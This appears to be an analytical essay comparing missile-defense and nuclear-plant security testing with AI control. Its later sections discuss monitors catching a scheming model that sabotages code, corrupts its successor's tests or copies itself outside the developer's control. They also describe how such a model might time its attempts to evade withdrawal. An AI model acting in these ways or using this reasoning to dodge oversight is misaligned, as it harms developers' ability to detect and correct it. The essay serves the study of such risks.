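The defender then has to tell them apart by how they look. A warhead is only about a meter long, and from far away it appears to an infrared sensor as a point of light. An attacker can release metal-coated plastic balloons that match its brightness and radar echo. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that the decoys don't have to resemble a bare warhead. Or the attacker can make every object different, by varying the shapes, coatings and tumbling, so that the defender has no standard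 appearance to look for. Breaking the rocket's spent final stage into pieces can add to the confusion.

The interceptor's own sensor first detects objects about a minute before impact and can make out their shapes only in the last few seconds. Ground radars can observe the objects for longer, but an attacker can design decoys to fool the radars or attack them directly. The atmosphere eventually strips away the light objects, but by then only about ten seconds remain before the warhead explodes.

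The physicists also mention a cruder countermeasure, a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere that blinds radars and infrared sensors. They think North Korea could do this. But their example uses a one-megaton bomb, at least four times as powerful as the largest device North Korea has tested, so a North Korean explosion might have a smaller effect.

One way around decoys is to hit the missile in its boost phase, before it has released anything. From the ground, sea or air this means having an interceptor within about 500 kilometers of the intercept point, and many of those points are deep inside China. Interceptors in orbit avoid the problem of location but create another one. Each satellite spends most of its time over the wrong part of the Earth, so the defender needs a great many to keep one within range. The physicists estimated how many:

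| North Korean attack | Interceptors in orbit, firing automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are minimums that assume every interceptor works and the defender leaves Alaska and some northern cities unprotected. CBO's estimate of 7,800 satellites for ten missiles falls within the same range.

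North Korea's Hwasong-15 missile burns for 289 seconds, while its Hwasong-18, which it flew three times in 2023, burns for about 170. The shorter burn alone multiplies the number of interceptors needed by four, or by about seven if the defender is to have time to decide whether to fire. Both missiles belong to a small force of the kind that defense planners have always called limited.

Another North Korean missile might cost about $20 million, and the physicists estimated that the United States would have to spend roughly a thousand times as much on interceptors in orbit to match it. They acknowledged that cheaper commercial launches could reduce the American cost by a factor of ten or more, but a ratio of a hundred to one would still heavily favor North Korea.

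### Small, poor and not necessarily simple

American planners assumed that a country able to afford only a few missiles would also equip them with only simple countermeasures, because poverty seemed to impose both limits. But a countermeasure such as a balloon is cheap and relies on old, public physics. Building a nuclear warhead and a rocket that can carry it across the Pacific is much harder.

The government had evidence against the limit on skill before it fielded any interceptors. In 1999, the year Congress passed the Act, American intelligence agencies assessed that countries such as North Korea would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles. The agencies listed simple balloon decoys, chaff, jammers and broken-up boosters among the likely ones, and thought that Russia and China would probably be willing to sell the technology.

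North Korea has since shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage and launch several shorter-range missiles at once. In June 2024 it claimed to have tested a missile with three separately guided warheads and a decoy, although South Korean video suggests that the test failed. It has not demonstrated a decoy on an ICBM, and nobody outside the country knows whether its decoys would fool American sensors. Lookalike decoys may need flight tests to be trusted, but balloons that hide a warhead might need only ground tests, which outsiders would not see. The case against the bound therefore rests more on how easy the countermeasures are to build than on proof that North Korea has built them.

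Some supporters of missile defense now accept the point. Peters thinks North Korean or Iranian missiles and countermeasures may come to rival Russia's and China's "in sophistication, if not in numbers". He doubts the existing interceptors are still enough to stop an attack by a rogue state.

An AI developer would make the same mistake by assuming that a model that does badly on long programming tasks could not recognize a test or hide its goals. Both are less demanding than long programming tasks, so doing badly on those tasks is poor evidence that the model can't do either.

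### What the program's defenders answer

The Pentagon's testing office, which rates the system more highly than its critics do, concluded in 2024 that Ground-based Midcourse Defense had demonstrated the ability to defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, if it could use its full planned set of sensors. That matches the 1999 limit almost word for word, and the physicists quote the finding without much disagreement. The dispute is over whether a real attacker would stay within that limit. In 2021 the same office had said that the program's computer models lagged behind realistic threats in how they handled countermeasures, debris and the size of an attack.

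The Missile Defense Agency is also building a better interceptor. Each one will carry several devices that can home in on separate objects, so the defender can shoot at more decoys. The agency plans to deploy 21 of them, starting around 2028, at more than half a billion dollars each. The physicists agree that this may help when the sensors cannot pick out the warhead, because the attacker then needs more decoys.

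Another reply is that the defense can be useful without being reliable. The agency argues that successful tests make missiles less valuable to potential adversaries. The 2022 policy review claimed only that the system would make an attacker less sure of success, prevent small nuclear strikes meant to coerce the United States, reassure allies, and reduce the damage if deterrence failed. The physicists recognized most of these possible benefits but left them out of their study. They judged a defense by whether it could prevent the death and destruction that North Korean missiles would cause, so their finding does not settle whether the system deters anyone.

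Peters uses the deterrence argument to propose a new bound. He wants a defense able to destroy at least a hundred nuclear-armed missiles, whether from China, North Korea or Russia. An enemy might be tempted to fire a dozen and hope that the United States would give in. Against such a defense, it would have to fire more than a hundred to be confident of getting through, and an attack of that size would almost certainly bring massive nuclear retaliation. The bound is set at the point above which deterrence should protect the country, which is a better reason for choosing a number than what the defender is able to build.

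The proposal still works only if the defense can stop a hundred missiles or the enemy thinks it can. Peters allows for the second possibility when he writes that Golden Dome must defeat, "or seem to be able to defeat", repeated waves of attack. But the attacker knows more than the defender about how good its own decoys are, and if it trusts that the interceptors cannot tell them from warheads, the interceptors will not deter it much.

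This objection is weaker against the claim about reducing damage, because that claim does not depend on what the enemy believes. The physicists estimate that one warhead on a major American city could kill a million people. An interceptor that stopped one of several warheads would save many lives, even though the physicists' standard would still count the defense as a failure.

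## What counts as success for a defense that is not perfect

The physicists and the supporters of missile defense could agree on how many warheads a system would stop and still disagree about whether it works, because they measure success differently. There are at least four possible measures. The *share intercepted* is the proportion of attacking missiles that the defense destroys. *Damage prevented* is the harm the attack would have done with no defense, minus the harm it did. The *chance that nothing gets through* is the probability of stopping every missile in an attack. *Endurance* is how long the defenders can last before running out of interceptors or losing the radars that guide them.

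A defense can do well on one measure and badly on another. Iran's missile attacks on Israel and the Gulf states since 2024 provide evidence on all four measures, but the governments involved released only some of their numbers and had reasons to make themselves look good.

### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose a defense has a leakage rate of 8 percent, so it stops each missile with probability 0.92. Its chance of stopping every missile in an attack of ten is 0.92^10, or 43 percent. If the leakage rate is 16 percent, the chance falls to 0.84^10, or 17 percent.

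| Leakage rate | Expected hits from 10 missiles | Chance of stopping all 10 | Chance of stopping all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 8% | 0.8 | 43% | 0.02% |
| 16% | 1.6 | 17% | Less than one in a million |

If the share of missiles intercepted drops from 92 to 84 percent, the number of hits doubles, and the chance of intercepting all ten missiles in a ten-missile attack falls by more than half.

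These figures hold only if the outcomes for the missiles are independent. If the failures share a cause, such as a blinded radar, they come in clusters. In the extreme case, a defense with 8 percent leakage stops all ten missiles 92 percent of the time and none of them the other 8 percent. The average number of hits is the same as before, but the defense stops every missile much more often, and its failures are far worse.

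A conventional warhead can destroy a building, and halving the number of hits does about half the damage, so the share intercepted is a fair measure of how well the defense worked. But one nuclear warhead hitting a city would be a catastrophe, and no government could risk a war just because it expected to stop nine out of ten, so the chance that none gets through matters most.

Fetter and Wright's *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (2025) applies this distinction to Iran's two attacks on Israel in 2024. Fetter and Wright estimate that Israel and its allies stopped 80 to 85 percent of the ballistic missiles they tried to stop. (The Israeli military's figure of 99 percent for the April attack included slow drones, and aircraft shot down nearly all of those.) At that rate, the chance of stopping all ten missiles in a ten-missile nuclear attack would be only 11 to 20 percent.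 Fetter and Wright expect the real chance to be lower, because long-range nuclear missiles would carry decoys and Iran's missiles did not.

The share of missiles intercepted can also mislead about conventional attacks. In October 2024 at least 32 missiles hit Israel's Nevatim airbase, but the base stayed open and no aircraft were damaged, even though one missile struck a hardened shelter for F-35s. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts*, a think-tank study of the later fighting, attributes the hits to Iran firing more missiles at the base than the defenses could engage. Fetter and Wright think the defenders may have deliberately let many through to save interceptors for the cities. If they are right, the low share intercepted at Nevatim partly reflects a sensible decision.

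### The twelve-day war of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel until a ceasefire on June 24. Israel has several layers of defense. Arrow-3 intercepts ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, and Arrow-2 intercepts them inside it. David's Sling covers the middle range, and Iron Dome was originally for short-range rockets. The United States added THAAD batteries on land and SM-3 interceptors on ships.

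Israel's Defense Ministry reported that defenses intercepted 86 percent of Iran's ballistic missiles in the June 2025 war, according to FDD's *Israeli Assessment of Recent Conflict With Iran Reveals 86 Percent Success Rate* (2025). The Israeli military had given rates of 90 to 95 percent during the war. The following March, it put the June rate at roughly 80 percent when comparing it with better results in a new war (Ynetnews' *Day 20*).

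Reported success rates vary partly because they use different denominators. *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel 2025) counts 574 missiles that Iran launched at Israel. The defenders tried to stop 322 and destroyed 273, while 49 hit populated areas, bases or infrastructure. The other 252 probably broke down in flight or fell on open ground. The defenders intercepted 85 percent of the missiles they tried to stop but 48 percent of all those launched, and 91 percent of the launches did no serious harm.

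Outsiders have to guess how many of Iran's missiles malfunctioned. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, assumes that a quarter of about 550 did, which gives an interception rate of 84 to 86 percent. If about half had malfunctioned, as in April 2024, the same number of hits would imply an interception rate of about 78 percent.

The defense seems to have become less effective as the war went on. Faucon and Smith (2025) report in *Through Trial and Error, Iran Found Gaps in Israel's Storied Air Defenses* that 8 percent of Iran's missiles got through in the first half of the war and 16 percent in the second. On June 22, two days before the ceasefire, 10 of 27 got through. Iran had switched from large night barrages to smaller salvos fired at varying times and from more places, and it had used more of its advanced missiles.

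The data came from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), the Washington think tank where Cicurel works. JINSA has long campaigned for the regional defense network it was assessing. An Israeli analyst, Mora Deitch, cautioned that the percentages leave out missiles destroyed outside Israeli airspace, where Arrow-3 makes many of its interceptions, and don't distinguish missiles the defenders missed from those they allowed to land in open areas (Ynetnews' *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war*). Both choices make the leakage look worse. JINSA's totals, 49 hits from 574 launches, come to 8.5 percent for the whole war, which is hard to reconcile with 8 percent in one half and 16 percent in the other unless the counts followed different rules.

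The increase may also have been partly Israel's choice, since analysts noted that by the later days it was running short of interceptors and saving them for the most threatening missiles. If each missile had an independent 16 percent chance of getting through, ten or more hits out of 27, as on June 22, would happen less than 1 percent of the time. That result is less surprising because analysts singled out June 22 as Iran's best day, but it still suggests that the failures came in clusters.

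The defense did better on damage prevented. The Defense Ministry estimated that interceptions had saved more than $15 billion in property, while Cicurel puts the cost of the defense at $2.9 billion to $4.3 billion. That comparison doesn't count the lives saved. About 30 people died in Israel. Nobody can check the $15 billion, since it depends on where the destroyed missiles would have landed, but even half that amount would exceed the cost.

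The defense's weak point was its supply of interceptors. American forces reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors in twelve days. *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calculates that the United States had received only 534 for its operational stock. Researchers writing for the blog Arms Control Wonk counted at least 39 THAAD and 34 Arrow-3 interceptors in videos by a Jordanian photographer, who did not film every attack. They described the war as a race in which Israel had to destroy Iran's missiles and launchers before Iran used up Israel's interceptors, but the ceasefire came before anyone learned how close the race was.

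### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel began a larger campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. This time Iran fired at more than a dozen countries. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026) reports that by late March Iran had launched roughly 1,560 ballistic missiles and 3,770 drones, and that the defenders had intercepted over 90 percent of them. Lappin reports that the Israeli military claimed a 92 percent interception rate against more than 400 missiles. Some Gulf states reported rates of 80 to 90 percent, but the United States had not independently verified them, according to Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

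So the share intercepted was probably higher than in 2025. But Iran had changed its tactics, and some of the changes caused harm that an interception rate doesn't measure.

More than half of the missiles Iran fired at Israel carried cluster warheads, which scatter dozens of small bombs over several miles. An interceptor that hits such a missile too late may destroy it without stopping the bombs. An analyst told The New Arab that Israeli statements through March 27 indicated 9 hits by single warheads and 30 cases involving cluster warheads, but warned that Israel had released only fragmentary data. Armstrong (2026) counts about 450 missiles fired at Israel in the first four weeks. The leakage rate was therefore about 2 percent without the cluster cases and nearly 9 percent with them.

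JINSA found that the share of missiles fired at Israel that hit populated areas rose from 3 percent in the first two weeks to about 27 percent between March 13 and 22, mostly because of cluster warheads (The Jerusalem Post). Iran was firing few missiles by then, so the later rate had little effect on the overall average. Israel also reportedly chose not to intercept some of these missiles, to conserve interceptors.

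Iran also attacked the defense itself. It struck an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion and a radar in Jordan of the type that guides THAAD. Cicurel thinks cheap drones probably got through to several radar sites because the sensors were scanning for targets at high altitude. Without good radar data, defenders have less time and may need more shots for each missile. A drone that reaches a radar counts as only one leak, but it can make later missiles more likely to get through.

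Some single hits did great harm. One missile killed nine people in the Israeli town of Beit Shemesh, and the Pentagon estimated the damage from one strike on a naval headquarters in Bahrain at $200 million. On March 21, defenders tried several times to stop two missiles aimed at Arad and Dimona, in southern Israel, but failed, and nearly 200 people were injured. At sea, 14 of 26 known projectiles fired at ships hit their targets. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to tankers, since a few hits are enough to keep their owners away. Armstrong argues that Iran's missiles and drones succeeded strategically despite its heavy tactical losses.

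### Running out of interceptors

A rough formula shows why endurance depends so much on the attacker:

days of defense = interceptors in stock ÷ (missiles fired per day × interceptors used per missile)

Iran fired over 430 ballistic missiles on the first day of the 2026 war. The United States had about 2,330 Patriot interceptors. If the defenders had fired two interceptors at each missile, a stock of that size would have lasted less than three days at the first day's rate. By the second week Iran was firing fewer than 30 missiles a day, and at 30 a day the same stock would last about 39 days. The defense lasted largely because American and Israeli aircraft were destroying launchers. An AI developer who limits how often an untrusted model can act would make its defenses last longer in a similar way.

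The fighting stopped after 39 days, in early April, and resumed in July. CSIS estimated American stocks at both points from budget documents and public reports, because the real numbers are secret.

| | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| April estimate: stock before the war | 2,330 | About 360 |
| April estimate: used | 1,060–1,430 | 190–290 |
| July estimate: stock before the war | About 2,200 | 452 |
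| July estimate: left | 759–827 | 234–278 |

The April ranges appear in *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026), and the July ranges in *US Missile Reserves "Severely Depleted" in Iran Conflict* (2026) and Army Times. The two sets are inconsistent for THAAD. The April ranges imply that 70 to 170 interceptors were left, fewer than CSIS estimated in July, although the United States had received no new ones since 2023. CSIS seems to have raised its estimate of the prewar stock. A US official told reporters that the July figures roughly matched actual use, while the Pentagon's spokesman said the military had everything it needed (ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026)).

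A stockpile that is adequate against one adversary can be badly inadequate against another. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* concluded in April that the United States could keep fighting Iran under any plausible scenario, and that the danger lay in a later war, above all with China. CSIS did not expect stocks to recover until 2029, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026).

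By November the Trump administration was considering whether to resume the war, and *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) described a few American munitions as critically short. American intelligence reportedly believed that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of its prewar stock (Ben Ari (2026), on the Israeli news site Ynet). Iran would then have about two to three times as many missiles as the United States had Patriot interceptors left in July. Israel has upgraded David's Sling, which missed the missiles at Arad and Dimona, to provide a cheaper defense against ballistic missiles, according to Ben Kimon (2026), also on Ynet.

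### Which AI harms people can recover from

An AI developer could use the same four measures, but the share intercepted is much harder to know. A missile that gets through does visible damage, whereas people may never notice a subtle flaw that a model deliberately puts into a program. A developer who has caught three attempts at sabotage cannot tell whether there were three or three hundred. Red teams can measure the share caught in a test because they know how many attempts they made.

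How long an AI control system can keep working depends mainly on people's attention. Anthropic's monitors already flag far more records than people review. Unlike a stock of Patriot interceptors, reviewers' hours renew every week, but false alarms can use them up much as decoys use up interceptors.

Which measure a developer should care about most depends on the harm. A harm resembles a conventional warhead if people can repair it at a bearable cost and can learn something by catching the attempt. It resembles a nuclear warhead if one success is enough to do damage that nobody can undo. Several harms fit neither description well:

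| What a misaligned model might do | Could people undo it? | Would they notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete files that have backups | Yes | Probably soon |
| Plant a flaw in a company's software | Usually, once they find it | Perhaps not for months |
| Do poor safety research on purpose | They could redo the work but not regain the time | It may look like honest failure |
| Corrupt the training or testing of its successor | Only if they find out before relying on the successor | Perhaps not |
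| Copy itself to computers outside the developer's control | Probably not | Perhaps, but too late |
| Help someone cause mass deaths | No | Yes, but too late |

Deleting files is the most like a hit by a conventional warhead, and a developer could reasonably tolerate some successful attempts. For the last two rows, the only measure of much use is the chance that nothing gets through. If a model had a thousand opportunities to escape, and the safeguards had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each time, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63 percent.

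A developer might treat the harms in the middle like conventional hits because each may be small and reparable, but they accumulate if nobody notices them. Corrupting a successor's tests could be especially serious because it would weaken the defense against everything that came afterward. For the same reason, a drone strike on a radar does more harm than the loss of the radar's price.

A developer can sometimes prepare for a harm so that it does less damage or is easier to undo. At Nevatim air base, shelters and dispersed aircraft kept 32 missile hits from having much effect, and FPRI recommends more protection of that kind because it costs less than interceptors. Similarly, backups make lost files recoverable, and keeping an older model ready to take over could make it easier to undo the corruption of a newer one. None of these measures would bring back a model that had escaped, so the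 developer has to deny it any opportunity to escape.

### What catching one attempt is worth

When a Patriot destroys an Iranian missile, the next missile is just as dangerous. AI may be different, because a developer runs many copies of the same model with the same trained parameters. If one copy deliberately tries to sabotage its work, the others would probably do so in similar circumstances, so a developer that catches it can withdraw all of them at once.

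Suppose the developer catches each attempt independently with probability c and withdraws the model after the first catch. The expected number of successful attempts before the model is withdrawn is (1 − c) ÷ c. The table compares this with the expected number for a developer who stops each attempt it catches but keeps using the model for a hundred attempts.

| Chance of catching each attempt | Successes in 100 attempts if the model stays in use | Expected successes if the developer withdraws it at the first catch |
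|---|---|---|
| 92% | 8 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50 | 1 |
| 20% | 80 | 4 |

A detector that misses half of all attempts would be a terrible missile defense. If operators withdraw an AI model the first time they catch it, the same detector would let through about one successful attempt on average, which may be tolerable if the harm can be repaired. Withdrawal is not enough when a single success would cause the full harm, because the first attempt still works half the time.

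The calculation also assumes that attempts come one after another. If many copies acted at once, the developer would have no time to use what it learned from the first attempt. A scheming model might also anticipate being withdrawn. It would then have reason to make few attempts and save them for irreversible harms or for occasions when it was nearly sure to succeed. Fewer attempts would be a benefit, but the remaining ones would be more dangerous.

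Learning favors the defender more in AI control than in missile defense. Iran could see which of its missiles got through and adjust, which is probably one reason its hit rate rose. A copy of a model normally has no information about what happened to other copies. The defender's advantage would shrink if copies could communicate, or if a successor learned from accounts of how people had caught its predecessor.

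### Whether the developer would act

The whole benefit depends on the developer withdrawing the model, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would. The model may earn much of the company's revenue and write most of its code. Competitors would go on using theirs. An older replacement may be less capable, and it could have the same fault if it was trained in much the same way. If the developer has published the model's parameters, it cannot withdraw the model at all.

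The evidence may also be ambiguous. A deleted file could be a mistake, whereas a ballistic missile is clearly an attack. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is scheming. It then sees an incident that a scheming model would have a 20 percent chance of causing and a clumsy model a 2 percent chance. The chance that the model is scheming rises to about 53 percent. Some people in the company would find that intolerable, and others would say the odds are about even and ask for more data. Meanwhile, engineers could train the model not to repeat the incident, which might remove the bad goal or only teach the model to hide it.

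If the developer acts on a catch with probability w, the expected number of successes before withdrawal becomes (1 − c) ÷ (c × w). With a 50 percent chance of catching each attempt, a developer who always acts should expect one success. A developer who acts on one catch in ten should expect ten, and would need to raise its detection rate to about 90 percent to get back to one. Making withdrawal more likely can therefore help as much as improving the monitors, but a red-team test measures only the monitors.

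A developer who keeps the model may still take smaller steps, such as cutting its access, reviewing more of its work or warning other companies. These steps are easier to take than withdrawal, so they are more likely to happen. They may be enough when the harm can be repaired, but they leave more risk when it cannot, because a model that has already been caught once gets more chances to succeed.

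## Whether a test opponent can stand in for the real one

A developer who wants to know how often its monitors would catch a scheming model has to find out from a red-team test. Missile defenders and nuclear plants also learn about their defenses from staged attacks. All of them rely on the same inference:

1. The defense beat the red team.
2. The red team is at least as able as the real adversary.
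3. So the defense would beat the real adversary.

The conclusion follows if "able" means able to beat this particular defense, but either premise can be false. The defense may have won by luck, or under conditions that a real attacker would never accept. The red team may have less skill, time, knowledge or desire to win than the adversary.

A red-team win is easier to interpret. If a weak opponent gets through, a stronger one probably could too, so nobody has to work out how the two compare. The main exception is a test that gave the red team an unfair advantage.

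### What a clean record proves

Luck is the easier problem. If a defense fails at rate p, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after a clean record. After 300 trials with no failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this limit, so 30 clean trials give a limit of about 10 percent and 3,000 give about 0.1 percent.

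That confidence applies only to the opponent used in the trials. In the earlier example, a defense always stops ninety-nine types of attack and never stops the hundredth. A red team that picks a type at random each time has a 95 percent chance of finding the gap within 300 attempts. A red team that has never thought of the hundredth type will not find the gap however many attempts it makes, so the test needs a better red team rather than more trials. A real attacker who knows about that type will succeed on the first try.

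The trials and the layers of the defense also have to be independent. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting a warhead. If their misses are independent, two interceptors have a 96 percent chance of at least one hit. But if the enemy has a decoy that draws every interceptor in one attack out of ten, adding interceptors can't raise the chance of a hit above 90 percent.

| Interceptors fired | Chance of a hit if misses are independent | Chance of a hit if a decoy fools all of them one time in ten |
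|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 99.8% | Just under 90% |

In the table, a single interceptor is assumed to do equally well in both defenses, so a tester who fires one at a time cannot tell them apart. When operators fire four, the defense with the shared weakness lets through about sixty times as many warheads. A tester who fires pairs would need roughly 70 tests to have a good chance of noticing the difference. It is much quicker to put a convincing decoy in a test and see what the interceptors do.

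### Twenty flight tests in twenty-five years

The American Physical Society counts 20 intercept tests of Ground-based Midcourse Defense since 1999, 11 of which destroyed the target. The tests were not all alike, because the interceptors carry three versions of the device that homes in on the target, and each version has its own record. Even if the tests had been alike, 11 hits in 20 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent.

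Firing several interceptors at each object could make a 55 percent success rate less worrying. Operators plan to fire four or five, and four shots at 55 percent have a 96 percent chance of at least one hit if the shots are independent. But the Missile Defense Agency has tested a salvo only once, with two interceptors, so flight tests have barely examined that assumption.

The tests were also easier than a real attack would be. For every successful test, the agency picked a time of day when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Only two tests used a simulated warhead from an intercontinental-range missile, and none involved several missiles at once. The physicists describe the tests as scripted and "designed for success", and the Pentagon itself has consistently rated them low in realism.

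The most serious shortcoming is the treatment of decoys, because an attacker can gain so much from them. As of 2021, no flight test had included complex countermeasures. When the agency included decoys, it made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor beforehand to tell them apart by that difference. Such a test can show that the interceptor follows its instructions, but a real attacker would try to make those instructions useless.

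The Missile Defense Agency has some reasons for testing this way. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and few spare interceptors are available. Engineers sensibly test a new machine under easy conditions first, because a failure in a hard test may not show which part went wrong. But the system has been in service since 2004, and the Navy flies its Trident II missile about five times a year. The agency also wants its tests to persuade other countries that their missiles would fail. Tests for that purpose have to succeed, so they call for a different opponent from tests meant to find weaknesses, which are useful when they fail.

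Vice Admiral Jim Syring, who ran the Missile Defense Agency in 2017, disagreed with the criticism. After an interceptor hit an ICBM-class target for the first time that year, he told reporters that the test was realistic and replicated a threat the agency was worried about, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. The hit was an advance because ICBM warheads are much faster than the targets in earlier tests. But a target that matches a missile's speed and range may still lack the countermeasures an engineer would develop over years of trying to fool the interceptor.

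An outside group had proposed adding such an engineer. In 2010, Congress ordered a study of the decoy problem from JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon. JASON recommended giving government-sponsored laboratories and academic groups full inside knowledge of the relevant programs so they could review them critically and supply red teams. The agency took seven years to release an unclassified summary.

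*Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the latest public assessment by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), covers the year to September 2025. It repeats the office's earlier finding about small, simple attacks, but lists realistic representation of the threat first among the program's five main challenges. Adversaries are developing missiles faster than the agency develops targets and computer models to represent them, a problem the office has reported since 2021. The agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability, with realism a lesser concern. In the only flight event that year in which the homeland system engaged an ICBM-like target, a new radar in Alaska tracked a real object, but the interception was simulated.

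Simulations can fill some of the gaps, because a computer can run thousands of attacks that would be too expensive to fly. But their results depend on what the programmers assume about the enemy. If they assume that the sensors can pick out a warhead, simulated successes add no evidence that the sensors can. DOT&E wants people outside the agency to check the models, and reports that this work is now faster but still has significant gaps. In 2024 the agency stopped funding a simulation of the whole system that DOT&E considers necessary for a full assessment. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) found a similar weakness in the program for the next interceptor, whose simulations did not fully represent how the military would use it.

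Shorter-range defenses have had a better test, because Iran has fired real missiles at them. DOT&E says the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of those battles was highly valuable, partly because it identified features the agency should add to its tests. Ground-based Midcourse Defense has never faced a real attack, so its red team is the only opponent anyone can learn from, and that team has been undemanding.

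### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants face a more determined test opponent. Since 2005 the law has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold mock attacks at least once every three years. Inspectors spend a week at the plant studying the guards' positions and plans, and members of the military's Special Operations Command help them design attacks on the weak points. A mock adversary force rehearses the attacks and later carries them out with laser weapons and simulated explosives. It tries to "destroy" enough safety equipment that a real attack would have damaged the reactor core or the spent fuel. A separate shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

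According to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors oversaw 33 mock attacks in 2025 and judged the defense effective in 30, marginal in 1 and ineffective in 2. (One of the 18 inspected sites was a fuel facility, so not all 33 took place at power plants.) The defense is marginal if the guards save the plant but the attackers destroy some of the equipment they targeted, and ineffective if the attackers destroy everything they would have to destroy to damage the fuel.

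Two failures in 33 is 6 percent, but a sample this small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 20 percent. Results from other years narrow the range somewhat. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 through 2025, with none in 2020 or 2024. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) puts the current failure rate at about 5 to 10 percent of plants a year. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has long criticized the agency, but he also says that security has improved significantly. In the 1990s, mock attackers beat 27 of the 57 plants they tested, even though the owners had strengthened the plants' defenses beforehand.

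People who have toured the site and read the guards' plans design the mock attacks, which gives the attackers one advantage over most terrorists. But the attackers may use only what the design basis threat allows, and the plant has at least two weeks to object that a scenario is unrealistic or exceeds that threat. The nuclear industry also manages both teams of attackers, one through the Nuclear Energy Institute and the other through the power companies Entergy and NextEra, although NRC inspectors and military advisers watch both teams for conflicts of interest.

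### The dispute over who runs the exercises

The industry has wanted to take over the exercises since the 1990s. The NRC canceled its earlier program in 1998 after the embarrassing results, then restored it when dissenting staff went to the press. The industry then proposed that plants test themselves while the NRC watched. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the tests, called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". According to Lyman, the NRC was about to adopt the proposal when the September 11 attacks made it politically impossible.

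In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute again asked the NRC to stop running mock attacks. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) instead proposed that the NRC run two exercises at each plant every three years. The agency's staff argued that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack, and that simulation problems can spoil it. They were willing to let plants write the detailed scenarios if the NRC chose the main elements and approved the result.

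In April 2026 the commissioners went further than their staff, who had recommended two exercises, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). They kept one NRC exercise per inspection for now. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) directs the agency to switch to observing a single plant-run exercise after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028.

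The NRC says its wider overhaul of security inspections preserves their basic goals with about half the resources. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) adds that the agency will keep its authority to review and approve scenarios. The commissioners also told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines. In the Union of Concerned Scientists statement *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman responded that the change would create a "stage-managed event" and an unacceptable potential for conflicts of interest.

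The NRC's documents support much of Lyman's objection. Federal law requires the agency to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the exercises. A background paper by the NRC staff lists three ways the agency does this: an independent mock adversary force, standard laser equipment, and scenarios that the NRC writes with little help from the plant. According to the paper, exercises run by the plants use none of the three. Without these measures, a plant's managers would choose both the defenders and the opponent. The NRC could still require some of the measures after 2028, since its staff have until June of that year to present a transition plan.

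Two other planned changes weaken the opponent even while the NRC still runs the exercises. The staff plan to adopt a scoring system, which the industry is developing, that limits how many features of the design basis threat one scenario can combine. Their reasons are that an attack combining every permitted weapon and tactic may be less likely than a simpler one, and that the Department of Energy already scores its scenarios in a similar way. They also plan to stop testing certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, because an unrealistic simulation can make good guards look bad. But the design basis threat already limits the adversary. If the red team has to stay well below that limit, beating it no longer shows that a plant can withstand every attack within the limit.

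The results will also be harder to track over time. The staff proposed dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective", which they said had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and arguments over scenarios. The commissioners agreed to change how the agency describes outcomes. Guards may learn more from an exercise if it isn't scored. But the staff acknowledged that they would no longer formally judge the outcome for the annual report to Congress, so readers could not calculate a failure rate for 2029 to compare with the 6 percent for 2025. The staff also wrote that mock attacks still reveal weaknesses that plans and documents do not.

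### Testing the model itself

AI developers have an advantage that missile defenders and nuclear guards lack. The United States cannot test its defenses against North Korea's own missiles and engineers, but a developer can use the model it is worried about as the red team, so the test opponent has exactly the adversary's abilities. The developer can also repeat the test as often as it likes. If all 20 missile intercept tests had succeeded, the Missile Defense Agency could have said with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 14 percent. A developer can run 30,000 trials and, if all of them are clean and independent, lower that limit to 0.01 percent.

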